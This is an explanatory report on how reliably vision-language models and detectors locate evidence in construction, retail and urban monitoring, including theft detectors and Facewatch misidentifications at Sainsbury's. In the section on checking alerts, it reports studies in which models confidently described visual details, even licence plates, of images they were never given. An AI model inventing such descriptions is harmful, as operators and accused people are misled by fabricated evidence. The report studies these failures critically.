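# Reliability of Visual Grounding in Retail, Industrial and Urban Monitoring

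## What is visual grounding, and which monitoring systems rely on it?

Visual grounding is the link between a model's statement about an image and the region of the image that makes the statement true or false. The term comes from research on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. In *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) trace it to a narrower task, in which a model has to find the one object in an image that a phrase describes. They prefer a broader definition that also covers questions and instructions, where the text may not describe the part of the image that determines the answer. Monitoring needs the broader definition because camera systems in shops, factories and streets mostly have to judge a scene, and a person then acts on the judgement.

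Suppose a monitoring system on a building site sends a supervisor the alert "worker without a helmet near the excavator". The alert contains four claims: there is a worker, the worker has no helmet on, there is an excavator, and the two are close together. The evidence region is the part of the image that a careful person would need to see to check all four. Here it includes the worker's head, the excavator with its boom and bucket, and the ground between them. A rectangle around only the worker would be enough to check for the helmet, but not to check how close the excavator is.

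People decide where an evidence region begins and ends, and a model's score depends on how they do it, which varies between studies. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, uses two collections of these judgements. For one, researchers tracked people's mouse movements across an image while they answered a question about it. The other lists the objects that matter to each question. In *AVA-VLM*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) draw a rectangle around every worker in a building-site image who breaks a protective-equipment rule, then merge the rectangles into one. If two such workers stand at opposite ends of the picture, the merged rectangle also covers everyone in between, including people in full equipment.

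### Three claims about one alert

An engineer who reports that a model "looked at the right place" could mean any of the following:

1. The model outputs the right region. Asked for a location, it returns rectangles around the bareheaded worker and the excavator.
2. The model's internal attention falls on the right region. Attention here means numerical weights that set how much each patch of the image contributes to a step of the computation.
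3. The answer depends on the right region. If the worker puts on a helmet, or walks thirty metres away from the machine, the alert goes away.

People easily confuse these claims, but only the claim about dependence implies that the evidence affected the output. A model could draw a perfect rectangle around the worker and still raise the alert because workers and excavators tended to appear together in its training images of danger. Attention to the right region doesn't establish dependence either. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026), a study of false alarms about excavators, cites work in which the deeper layers of VLMs attended to the correct evidence region even when the final answer was wrong. Researchers still dispute whether attention explains a model's answer.

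*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) tests whether a model's answer depends on the relevant objects in a picture. The model gets the same question under three conditions: with all the objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. A well-grounded model keeps its answer when it has only the relevant objects and changes it when it has only the irrelevant ones. Both conditions are needed because a model that ignores the picture also keeps its answer when the irrelevant objects are removed, and only removing the relevant objects shows that it does. The study used older models that received a picture as a list of objects, which made objects easy to remove. With a current VLM, someone usually has to edit the picture.

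The evidence that training a model to point well also makes its answers depend on what it points to is mixed at best. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit report early work suggesting that such training makes models more accurate, but also a later study that found no causal link between it and fewer hallucinated objects (objects that a model mentions but that are not in the image).

In Zhou's account of the excavator alert, visual grounding can fail at three steps. The model has to perceive the worker and the machine, encode where one stands relative to the other, and use that relation to select an answer. A fault at any step can produce the same wrong alert, so an engineer cannot tell from the number of wrong alerts which step to repair.

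### How a model outputs a location

Most monitoring systems built before VLMs rely on a detector, a model that outputs bounding boxes with class labels and confidence scores. A bounding box is a rectangle given by coordinates, usually its left, top, right and bottom edges. The detector estimates these coordinates, a procedure called box regression. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a current detector from Meta in which each layer predicts a correction to the previous layer's box and whether the object inside matches the request.

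Older detectors such as the YOLO family work from a fixed list of categories, so one trained on "helmet" and "excavator" cannot label a forklift. SAM 3 accepts any short noun phrase, which raises the problem of the absent target, an object that the user asks for but the image does not contain. To handle this, SAM 3 computes a separate score for whether the object is in the image at all and multiplies it by each candidate box's match score. If the presence score for "excavator" is 0.1, a box with a match score of 0.9 gets a final score of 0.09, and any sensible threshold removes it.

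A VLM, by contrast, usually writes its coordinates as text. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into vectors, and a language model takes in those vectors with the question and generates the answer piece by piece. Some models write the coordinates as ordinary digits, while others round each position to one of a fixed set of symbols. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a widely used family of open models, specifies coordinates from 0 to 1,000 regardless of image size. On a frame 1,920 pixels wide, a horizontal value of 500 means pixel 960, and one step covers almost two pixels. The previous version did not use this scale, so an auditor who switches versions but keeps the old conversion will draw boxes in the wrong place and may blame the model.

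Writing coordinates one after another is slow when a scene holds many objects. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model that produces many coordinates in parallel, along with a slower version that writes them in sequence. The paper reports that the slower version averages 72.42% over 30 grounding benchmarks, against 71.35% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra. Those benchmarks mix object detection with reading text, finding buttons on screens and pointing tasks for robots, so the averages are little guide to performance on a rainy site camera. They do suggest that even the best models of September 2026 still fail at a good deal of ordinary pointing.

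Other designs use a separate module to produce the final box or outline. In *SATGround* (2025), a system for satellite and aerial images, the language model passes its spatial prediction to a small network that regresses the box coordinates. In *GenSeg-R1* (2026), a VLM writes a box and two points inside it, and a segmentation model uses them to mark the object's exact pixels. The VLM can output "no target" instead if the target is absent. If the VLM picks the wrong worker, the segmentation model will still draw a crisp outline around that worker, so a crisp outline is not evidence that the VLM chose correctly.

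### When does a box count as correct?

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. If the true box around the worker is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the model outputs a box of the same size shifted sideways by 50 pixels, the two share 50 × 200 = 10,000 pixels. Together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 10,000 = 30,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.33. Evaluators commonly require more than 0.5, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes, so this box fails.

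The rule is stricter for distant people because their boxes are smaller. If a box of width w is shifted sideways by d, the IoU is (w − d)/(w + d), which falls to 0.5 when d is a third of w. The rule therefore allows an error of 33 pixels for the worker in the example, but only 4 pixels for a worker far from the camera who is 12 pixels wide. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, 4 pixels is about two steps on the Qwen3-VL scale.

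The rule can also be lax. A box that covers only the lower three quarters of the worker has an IoU of 0.75 and passes easily, but it may leave out the head, the only part that shows whether the worker is wearing a helmet.

### From camera to alert

In the older kind of monitoring chain, a camera supplies frames, a detector finds the worker and the excavator, a further step estimates the distance between them, and a hand-written rule raises an alert if they are too close. Zhou points out that engineers must design each rule, train each detector on labelled site images and calibrate each threshold to the camera's position. This chain is very useful to auditors because they can inspect every intermediate result. A VLM can replace the steps between the camera and the alert with a single question, "is the worker inside the excavator's swing zone?", and a single answer. The chain then contains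 no location information unless someone also asks the VLM for a bounding box.

In industry, *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* (Do and Pham, 2026) describes a system in which cameras at chosen points on a site feed video to the YOLOv8 detector. The detector checks in real time whether workers wear helmets, and the system sends automated alerts.

For cities, *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLM-based system for police and other investigators. The software takes one frame per second from surveillance video and asks the model a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" An unclear answer raises no alert. For each "yes", the software computes a confidence value from the probabilities of the words in the answer. Frames above a threshold go to a human officer with their time stamp, and the officer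 decides what they show. *VESSI* warns that the confidence value only ranks frames for review and should not be read as the probability that a crime took place.

The retail example, shoplifting, is one of the 13 crime categories in the same work and has 50 videos. Shoplifting is difficult for a system that judges one frame at a time because the evidence is typically a sequence (a hand takes an item, the item goes into a bag, the person passes the till) that no single frame contains. Cavasin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss continuity over time.

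All three examples are research systems, not documented installations, and they rely on grounding to different degrees. The helmet detector outputs boxes that a supervisor can check at a glance. VESSI's answers should depend on the right region of the frame, but it returns the whole frame without marking any region, so the officer has to find the evidence in it.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

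A false alarm is an alarm with no real event behind it. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real events that raise an alarm. Cavasin and colleagues checked 5,909 frames by hand and judged that 2,342 showed the activity the models were asked about and 3,567 did not. Averaged over three wordings of the question, the most selective of their four models, Qwen2.5-VL, had a recall of 25.35%, answering "yes" on about 594 of the frames with the activity. It also answered "yes" on 6.44% of the frames without the activity, which gives about 230 false alarms. Its precision is therefore about 594 out of 824, or 72%.

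So 28% of its positive answers were wrong, although it erred on only 6.44% of the uneventful frames. Vendors and critics can each call the figure they prefer the "false alarm rate", so it helps to check whether it is a share of positive answers or of uneventful frames. InstructBLIP, an older model in the same test, had a much higher recall of 95%, but its precision, calculated the same way, was 43%. Both models would have lower precision on ordinary footage, where the activity is rare, than in this test, where it was visible in 40% of frames.

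### Locating, identifying and following

Reports of camera failures often treat three different tasks as one. Locating means finding where a thing is in the image. Identifying means establishing who somebody is, typically by comparing a face with stored records and returning a name. Following means determining whether the person in this view is the same one who appeared earlier, perhaps on another camera.

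Carion and colleagues split SAM 3 into a detector that ignores identity and a tracker whose main job is to preserve it, because the detector should treat all workers alike while the tracker must tell them apart. On each new frame, the tracker carries the known outlines forward, the detector finds objects afresh, and the software matches the two sets by their IoU. A detection without a match starts a new track. An object's "identity" is only a running number that lasts as long as the clip. This matching fails across two cameras with separate views because the outlines share no pixels, so a system has to compare clothing, build or faces instead. Helmet monitoring has mostly not tracked identity. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) lists the lack of worker tracking across a shift among the persistent limits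 of earlier work.

Locating, tracking and identifying people can each fail in a different way. A system makes a location error if it draws the box around a bollard instead of the worker without a helmet. If two workers cross behind a lorry and the system swaps their ID numbers, it makes a tracking error, and the violation goes on the wrong worker's record even though the box is correct. If a shop detains a customer because face-matching software returned someone else's name, the error is in identification. The software may have located the face precisely, in which case a more accurate box would not have prevented the mistake.

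## Why does it matter where a model looks if its answer is right?

A model can give the right answer about an image without using the part of the image that makes the answer right. People who want monitoring systems to be grounded give four reasons why this matters. First, a model that relies on a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the test data but is not what the answer is about, may fail when the camera or site changes. Second, an operator can check only what the system points out. Third, a theft alert that identifies the wrong person harms that person even if someone else did steal something. Fourth, engineers can find the cause of a mistake faster if they know which part of the image produced it.

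### Shortcuts and new sites

Suppose all 100 workers on a building site wear high-visibility vests, 90 also wear helmets, and a model has learned to answer "helmet" whenever there is a vest. The model gets 90 workers right and misses all 10 bare heads. At another site, all 100 workers wear vests but only 60 wear helmets, so the model gets 60 right and misses all 40 bare heads.

Another model does use the head, but misclassifies one in ten bare heads and one in ten helmeted heads. It also scores 90% at both sites. At the first, it catches 9 of the 10 bare heads and raises 9 false alarms. At the second, it catches 36 of the 40 bare heads and raises 6 false alarms. Only this model is useful, even though both have the same accuracy at the first site.

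When a model reaches the right answer by relying on an irrelevant cue, researchers call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face. In the classic case from image recognition, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. A heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to the decision was concentrated on the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers cut the tag out, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse"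 when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari. Surveillance frames often carry a camera name or a time stamp, and a classifier could come to rely on these in the same way if most of its training images of theft came from one shop.

New data don't always expose a shortcut, though. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* tests models on questions whose typical answers differ from those in training. LXMERT, an older model, answered 53.5% of them correctly, but about two thirds of those correct answers came without good grounding. The paper also describes a harder test that changes the evidence itself, for example by replacing a cat with a dog in the data describing a picture, so that the correct answer changes too. LXMERT scored 42.0% on the original questions and 13.8% on the altered ones. So a shortcut fails when the change breaks the link between the cue and the answer. In the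 vest example, a new camera at a site with the same habits would leave the model's score at 90%.

### Answers about objects that are out of sight

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested whether seven current open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, still answer correctly when the object in question is not visible. They used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object, such as a baseball glove, is in a photograph. Of 300 questions, they kept 117 where the object was present and they could edit it cleanly.

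| What the model received | "Yes" answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 93–99% |
| Object's own pixels blacked out | 67–94% |
| Whole box around the object blacked out | 44–84% |
| Object replaced by an unrelated one (six models) | 27–63% |

Blacking out only the object leaves its silhouette. A glove-shaped hole at the end of a player's arm strongly suggests a glove, so answering "yes" is not necessarily a mistake. Replacing the object is the cleanest test because the only correct answer is "no". In this test, Qwen3-VL-4B still answered "yes" 27% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much older model, did so 63% of the time. With 117 images, percentages near 50% have a margin of error of about nine points.

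The models did use the pictures, since their accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%, about what guessing would give, when they received only a black image. They seem to have answered largely from the rest of the scene, because gloves are common on baseball fields. How much they did so depended on the questions. On another benchmark, MME, blacking out the box cut "yes" answers from 74–85% to 20–45%. These are general-purpose benchmarks, so the figures show that this kind of error occurs, but they are weak evidence of how often it would occur with helmets on a building site.

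Larger commercial models have a related problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Clues in the wording explain much of this, and lucky guesses at multiple-choice questions probably explain some, so the result shows flaws in the benchmarks as much as in the models. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image.

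### Does grounding predict performance on new data?

If shortcuts make models fail at new sites, better-grounded models should fail less often there. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) claim to have found this pattern in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They had eight models write out their reasoning step by step on three benchmarks: questions about short videos (STAR), navigation through buildings (R2R) and long multi-step instructions (TEACh). Separate detection, tracking and action-recognition software then checked the visual claims in each step against the footage. If the software confirms one of a step's two claims, the step scores 0.5. The "step grounding rate" is the average score over all steps.

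The paper reports that accuracy exceeds the grounding rate in all eight models, by 6.3 to 14.1 percentage points, and that the grounding rate correlates at 0.83 with how much of their accuracy the models retain on new data. Its results table only partly supports the claim about the gap. The 14.1 points come from the video questions, but the smallest gap there is GPT-4o's 5.5 points, not the 6.3 points for GPT-4V. For navigation, the gap ranges from 1.4 to 13.1 points, and on TEACh the grounding rate is higher than accuracy in six of the eight models. The gap is also hard to interpret because accuracy is a share of questions, while the grounding rate is a share of claims.

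The correlation rests on 24 data points, from eight models measured three times each. Accuracy and grounding rank the eight models in the same order on all three benchmarks, so it is hard to tell which of them predicts how well a model handles new data. On the video questions, the published figures give a correlation of 0.99 between a higher grounding rate and a smaller drop on new data, and 0.98 between higher ordinary accuracy and a smaller drop. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) had already found that ordinary accuracy strongly predicts accuracy on new data for a wide range of models, although the link was weaker for some datasets, including one of tissue images. It is therefore plausible that some models are better in general, which would explain both their higher grounding rates and their smaller drops.

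Rahman and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for accuracy, and a correlation of 0.68 remained. They also report that in every pair of models with accuracies within one point of each other, the better-grounded model lost less on new data, but their tables contain a counterexample. InternVL2-7B has a higher grounding rate than Video-LLaVA on all three benchmarks, and their accuracies are less than a point apart, yet InternVL2-7B lost slightly more on new data all three times (8.9 points against 8.6 on the video questions, for instance). With only eight models in the study, this counterexample is a serious problem for the claim.

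Experiments that change a model's grounding are better evidence than comparisons between models, but their results conflict. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied two methods that train a model to rely on regions that people consider relevant. Both methods raised accuracy from 40.1% to between 48% and 49% on a test whose common answers differ from those in training. When the researchers repeated the training with irrelevant or random regions, the gains were nearly the same. They concluded that the training had helped by reducing the model's reliance on typical answers, not by improving its grounding.

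*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* reports a more favourable result. When LXMERT's training consistently included accurate information about the relevant objects, its accuracy on the cat-to-dog test rose from 13.8% to 58.7%, and nearly all of those correct answers had good grounding. Grounding therefore seems to help when a change in the evidence should change the answer. It is much less certain that a buyer could use a grounding score to predict how well a system will do at the next site.

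### Checking an alert

An operator who receives the alert "worker without a helmet" and a frame with thirty workers has to inspect thirty heads, but only one if the alert includes a box around the worker. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit make the general point that when a model has to name a location, people can verify its output, whereas a fluent description may not correspond to anything in the image.

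Written explanations are a poor substitute for showing where a model looked. Asadi and colleagues asked models about images that they had not supplied, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, in some cases including car licence plates. The descriptions read like those of real images. If a camera feed failed and the software passed on only the question, an operator might get a normal-looking report, whereas a box drawn on an empty frame would reveal the problem.

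A box helps an operator catch errors only if it marks the right evidence, and a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B answered 69% of the questions correctly and Qwen3.6-27B answered 74%. But at picking out the evidence, the 4B model scored 0.35 and the 27B model 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. These scores don't measure whether operators with boxes catch more errors in practice.

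### The wrong person

Suppose a shop's system raises 100 theft alerts. A theft took place in 90 of those cases, but in 20 of the 90 the system marks a bystander instead of the thief. A test that only checks whether a theft took place counts those 20 as successes and puts the system's precision at 90%. Yet 30 of the 100 alerts mark someone who did nothing, 10 where there was no theft and 20 where someone else was the thief.

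Grounded accuracy is the share of cases in which both the answer and the indicated region are right. It excludes correct answers paired with the wrong region, so it can be far below ordinary accuracy. In one condition of *Composition, Not Conversation*, models answered 58.7% of questions correctly but got both the answer and the evidence right for only 9.0%.

Models are likely to mix up objects in crowded scenes. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, wrote 3,802 questions about images in which the target is surrounded by an average of 47.7 other objects of the same kind. On questions about a single object's attributes, the best model scored about 52.8% on real photographs. Scores rose by about 15.5 points on average when the researchers marked the target in the image instead of describing it in words, so a good part of the errors came from choosing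 the wrong object.

Some alerts don't depend on who is involved. If a machine stops whenever anyone reaches into it, it doesn't matter whose hand the system detected, as long as there was a hand.

### Finding the fault

The horse classifier also shows how knowing where a model looks helps engineers. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed the heatmap to the corner of the picture and discovered a flaw in a collection of 9,963 images that hardly anyone looks through in full. The accuracy score did not reveal this flaw. Similarly, an engineer who sees that the helmet model responds to the chest knows to collect pictures of people in vests without helmets next.

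Inspecting heatmaps one at a time can miss problems. The team looked through a second classifier's heatmaps for all 20 of its categories and noticed nothing wrong with the ones for aeroplanes. They discovered that the classifier relied partly on the padding at the edges of the image only after software sorted the heatmaps into groups. The padding made the pictures square, and around aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue.

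### When grounding matters less

Context can be good evidence. In the study by Lan and colleagues, "yes" answers fell further when the black area covered the whole box than when it covered only the object, which suggests that the surroundings carry information too. *Composition, Not Conversation* likewise warns that "relevant evidence is not sufficient evidence" once the rest of the scene is gone. Relying on context is fine if the context bears on the claim, as the ground between a worker and an excavator does. It is also fine if something blocks the view and the operator only wants to know what is probably there. But most safety alerts exist to catch exceptions to what usually goes together, such as a bare head above a vest, and in those cases the usual pattern gives the wrong answer. Relying on the usual pattern also causes false alarms when a model infers danger merely because a worker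 and an excavator are in the same picture.

A well-grounded answer can also be wrong. *VISTAQA* (2026), a benchmark that scores answers and regions together, includes an example in which every model shown located a blue vehicle accurately but placed it to the right of a truck instead of ahead of it. On the cat-to-dog test, an older model called UpDn had good grounding on 27.3% of the questions but got more than half of those wrong. A grounding score is therefore useful alongside an accuracy test but can't replace it.

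The hardest objection to answer is that a user may care only about the error rate. That is reasonable for someone who tests on footage from their own cameras, counts missed bare heads separately from false alarms, and repeats the test whenever something changes. Such a user would have caught the vest model's failure at the first site, because its recall for bare heads was zero.

Suppose everyone at a site wears a helmet and a vest except visitors, who wear neither. A model that looks for vests instead of helmets would then identify people without helmets with perfect precision and recall, and counting its errors at that site would not reveal the shortcut. It would fail the first time a worker in a vest took off a helmet. A small test can also hide errors, since a system that catches all 10 bare heads could still miss as many as 26% of them in the long run (the upper limit at 95% confidence).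 For rarer events, a site may have no test cases at all. Editing an image to remove the helmet but keep the vest can test for the shortcut before anyone gets hurt.

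## What has gone wrong in shops?

A system that reports a theft has to establish which hand took which item, where the item went, and whether the customer paid for it. A camera above the shelf may show the hand and the item, but it doesn't show the payment, which happens at the till.

Suppose a customer puts a bottle of shampoo in her coat pocket. If someone beside her reaches for the same shelf, their arms may overlap in the picture, and the software may attribute the customer's hand to the other person. Her body can hide the pocket when she turns. The movement may take less than a second, so a system that examines one frame per second can miss it. Even if the system describes everything at the shelf correctly, that doesn't establish theft, because she may still take the bottle out at the till and pay.

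### From a pause at the shelf to an alert

Commercial theft detectors usually rely on a model that the vendor has trained on recordings of thefts. Yagersew (2026), in *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models*, describes a cheaper design called Paza, which combines ready-made models and needs no such training (hence "zero-shot"). Yagersew, the paper's only author, works for the company that makes it. The system works as follows:

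1. In every frame, a detector finds people and objects such as bottles and bags. A tracker gives each person a running number, and a pose model estimates 17 points on the body, including the wrists.
2. The software keeps the last five seconds of video for each person.
3. A pre-filter decides whom to examine. The person must have stayed for at least three seconds and show one of three signals: an object close by, a wrist near the torso, or an object that disappears from the person's surroundings.
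4. If someone passes the pre-filter, the software picks five evenly spaced frames, crops them around the person and sends them to a VLM. The prompt asks about observable actions, such as putting an item in a pocket or tucking it under clothing, instead of asking whether the person is stealing.
5. The VLM answers "confirmed", "uncertain" or "normal", with a confidence score and a description of what it saw.

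Asking for observable actions is a good idea because a guard can check "placed a small object into the right jacket pocket" against the five frames. But the VLM returns no coordinates, and VLMs can still invent specific descriptions, as Asadi and colleagues found when they supplied no images.

The signals in the pre-filter are weak evidence that anyone has handled an item. The wrist signal requires a wrist to be within 30% of the person's height from the centre of the torso, or 51 cm for someone 170 cm tall. With ordinary body proportions, a wrist hanging at their side is only about 40 cm away, so almost anyone who stands still for three seconds could pass. A bottle can "disappear" because the customer picked it up or because she stepped in front of it. Yagersew made the filter permissive on purpose and relies on the VLM to reject the innocent cases.

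Timing is a more serious problem. The five frames come from the five seconds before the filter triggers, and the system then waits ten seconds before it examines the same person again, so the VLM gets frames from at most half of a customer's time at the shelf. If reaching for the shampoo triggers the filter, the frames show the customer before she pockets the bottle, and the next set starts about five seconds later, when the bottle may already be out of sight.

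Yagersew tested the VLM step with Qwen3.6-Plus on 169 clips staged in a controlled environment. The model flagged 51 of the 86 thefts and 6 of the 83 normal clips, for a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 59.3%. Yagersew attributes the missed thefts to actions that fell between the five frames and expects recall to be much higher in a shop, where the filter would select frames around the suspicious action. The timing of those frames is a reason to doubt that recall would improve so much.

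The test bypassed the pre-filter, and Yagersew had not measured the false alarm rate in use. The paper's figures allow a rough estimate. It expects 10 to 60 VLM calls an hour in a shop open 12 hours a day. If nearly all of these calls concern honest customers, and the VLM wrongly flags 7.2% of them as it did in the test, the shop would get about 9 to 52 false alarms a day. The test included only 83 normal clips, so the true rate of wrong flags could be about 3% to 15%, even on similar staged footage.

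The "uncertain" class is supposed to send ambiguous cases to a person for review, but an "uncertain" verdict raises an alert just as a "confirmed" one does, so the protection depends on how staff respond. The paper recommends that nobody confront a customer without human review. The reviewer would also have to check whether the customer paid, because no step in the system does. A customer who carries her shopping to the till in her own bag has done something the prompt lists as concealment, so the VLM could describe her actions accurately and still cause a false accusation.

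### Movement without appearance

Pose-based detection discards the picture and keeps only the positions of points on the body. A model learns how these points usually move in a shop and gives unusual movements a high anomaly score. Discarding the picture protects customers' privacy better than storing video, and it stops the model from directly using the colour of their clothes or skin. Some bias can remain because, as Yagersew notes, pose estimates may vary in accuracy with body type and clothing.

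Pose-based systems discard the picture and keep only points on the body, so they lose the item too. A hand moving to a hip produces much the same points whether it holds stolen razor blades or the customer's own phone. An alert can therefore indicate a person and a moment, but it contains no evidence about what the person took.

*From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (Yao, Rashvand and colleagues, 2026) tested three such detectors with footage from an American shop. Six cameras recorded almost 20 million frames of normal shopping over ten days. For the tests, researchers staged 898 thefts in the same shop, and its security team provided recordings of 53 real ones from a two-year period. The table shows the AUC-ROC of detectors trained on the shop's own footage. This is the probability that a random theft frame gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal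 frame, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Staged thefts | Real thefts |
|---|---|---|
| STG-NF | 87.2% | 63.2% |
| SPARTA | 74.9% | 58.2% |
| TSGAD | 52.0% | 62.2% |

The detector that scored best on staged thefts scored 24 points lower on real ones. Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to changes in cameras, layout and shoppers' behaviour. Part of the gap probably comes from the acting, because the staged thefts took place in the same shop, though its layout may well have changed over two years. The researchers spread their staged thefts evenly over five ways of hiding an item, while the real thieves most often hid items in their trousers. If thefts staged in a real shop are such a poor guide to real ones, Paza's results on laboratory clips deserve at least as much caution.

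The study also reports AUC-PR, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. STG-NF scored 38.4% on the real thefts. The paper reports that 44% of the test frames show theft, and with that share, random scores would achieve an AUC-PR of 44%. An AUC-PR of 38.4% would also be mathematically incompatible with an AUC-ROC of 63.2%. The researchers may have scored a different set of frames from the one described in the paper, so the AUC-PR figures are hard to interpret.

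Hidden body parts are also a problem for this method. Where the pose software could not find a joint, the researchers filled in its position from neighbouring frames, then smoothed the movement over eight frames, or about half a second. Smoothing removes jitter but can also flatten a quick hand movement. The researchers analysed only shelf areas with a clear view, so the scores are little guide to how well the method detects theft in poorly covered corners.

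The proposed remedy for changing conditions is to adapt the detector periodically. The detector scores new footage, and the software collects the frames with low anomaly scores as examples of normal behaviour. It adds one staged theft frame for every nine normal ones, retrains the detector once or twice a day, and sends the new version back to the shop. The alarm threshold stays fixed.

Adapting the detectors with regular updates worked better than training them only once in 91.6% of the comparisons, though that figure includes wins by any margin, however small. Half-day updates worked better than daily ones. Each update with half a day's footage took between 2 and 27 minutes on a server with three professional graphics cards, which few shops would have.

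Adaptation is also risky because nobody checks the frames that the software collects as normal. If a thief's movements get a low score, they become training examples of normal behaviour. The fixed threshold and the staged thefts are meant to limit this drift, but they cannot correct a detector that missed a common method of theft from the start.

### Cameras at the self-checkout

Checkout cameras can check payment more easily because the till records every scan. The software has to match each item a customer packs with a scan. Tesco has installed overhead cameras that do this, according to the OECD's *Tesco rolls out AI-powered 'VAR' cameras at self-checkouts to curb theft* (2025), an AI-generated summary. When the system detects an unscanned item, the screen shows the customer a replay.

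The replay shows the evidence to the person best able to correct a mistake, before anyone makes an accusation. Mistakes seem to happen. Sainsbury's introduced a similar system, and Particle News mentions customers who complained of false prompts for light items. Complaints are a poor measure of the error rate, since customers have no reason to report an unscanned item that the camera missed. To measure both false prompts and missed items, a shop would have to check a sample of baskets by hand, including those that triggered no prompt.

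### The wrong person at Sainsbury's

The most publicised harms in shops come from face matching, a different technology from visual grounding, and involve misidentifying people rather than getting a location wrong. Facewatch, a British company, supplies retailers with cameras that compare the faces of people who enter with a watchlist of people linked to earlier incidents. The software alerts staff when it finds a match.

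On 6 August 2026, Matt Arnold was at a self-checkout in the Sainsbury's in East Dulwich, south London. He had scanned his shopping and loyalty card and was waiting for someone to approve his alcohol purchase. Two managers told him he had to leave because they could not serve him after an incident earlier in the week. He told BBC London that staff said the AI had identified him.

Sainsbury's apologised the next day. In statements to Asian Trader, the retailer blamed human error, and Facewatch said it had sent a correct alert that the shop mishandled (*Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*). Facewatch also said the alert was about another person, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos*.

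LBC's *Sainsbury's suspends facial recognition technology at south London branch* reports that as Arnold left, he saw his face on an overhead monitor with a red circle around it, which is hard to reconcile with the companies' explanation. If the monitor circles every face it detects, the circle only showed where he was, and the explanation holds. If it circles only matches, the software misidentified him. To other customers the circle would have looked like an accusation, and the companies' public statements do not explain what it meant.

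Staff had made a similar mistake in January at the Elephant and Castle branch, where they took Warren Rajah's shopping and ordered him out. Paul's *Sainsbury’s apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket* reports that the alert was about another shopper, and Facewatch later confirmed that Rajah had never been on its database. In November, staff at the Bromley branch ejected a woman who had entered at the same time as a known shoplifter. HeadTopics' *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Error Bans Terminal Cancer Patient for Life* contradicts itself about whether the software or the staff confused the two, but Facewatch maintains that it flagged the right person.

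If the companies are right, the error in all three cases happened after the software had finished. The alert identifies someone who came through the door, and staff then have to find that person among the customers by eye. An alert can stay on their devices for up to an hour. By then the person may be in another aisle or may have left, while someone who looks similar is standing at the till. Nothing in the alert ensures that staff pick the person the software matched.

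Sainsbury's cites an accuracy figure of 99.98% in response to doubts about the system. According to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*, that figure covers two matching algorithms and a human check, up to the point when the alert reaches a shop worker's device. It excludes the next step, which Sainsbury's and Facewatch blame for the ejections.

It is also unclear what the remaining 0.02% is a share of. Facewatch sent 297,433 alerts to British retailers between January and June 2026. If 0.02% of those alerts were wrong, there would have been about 60 errors. If the figure refers to faces scanned, there would be 200 errors for every million customers. Facewatch rejects both readings, according to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners*, and describes the remainder as a tolerance band that further checks filter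 out before an alert reaches staff. If so, the figure doesn't measure how likely a customer is to be wrongly stopped.

Sainsbury's reports that theft, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% at the first two stores to trial the system, and that most of the people the system identified did not come back. Two stores are a small sample, and the fall in incidents doesn't show how many innocent people staff approached. The retailer planned to expand the system from about 55 stores in July to more than 200 by the end of 2026. Facewatch confirmed to TechRadar that alerts at East Dulwich have resumed since the incident (*Sainsbury’s 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper*).

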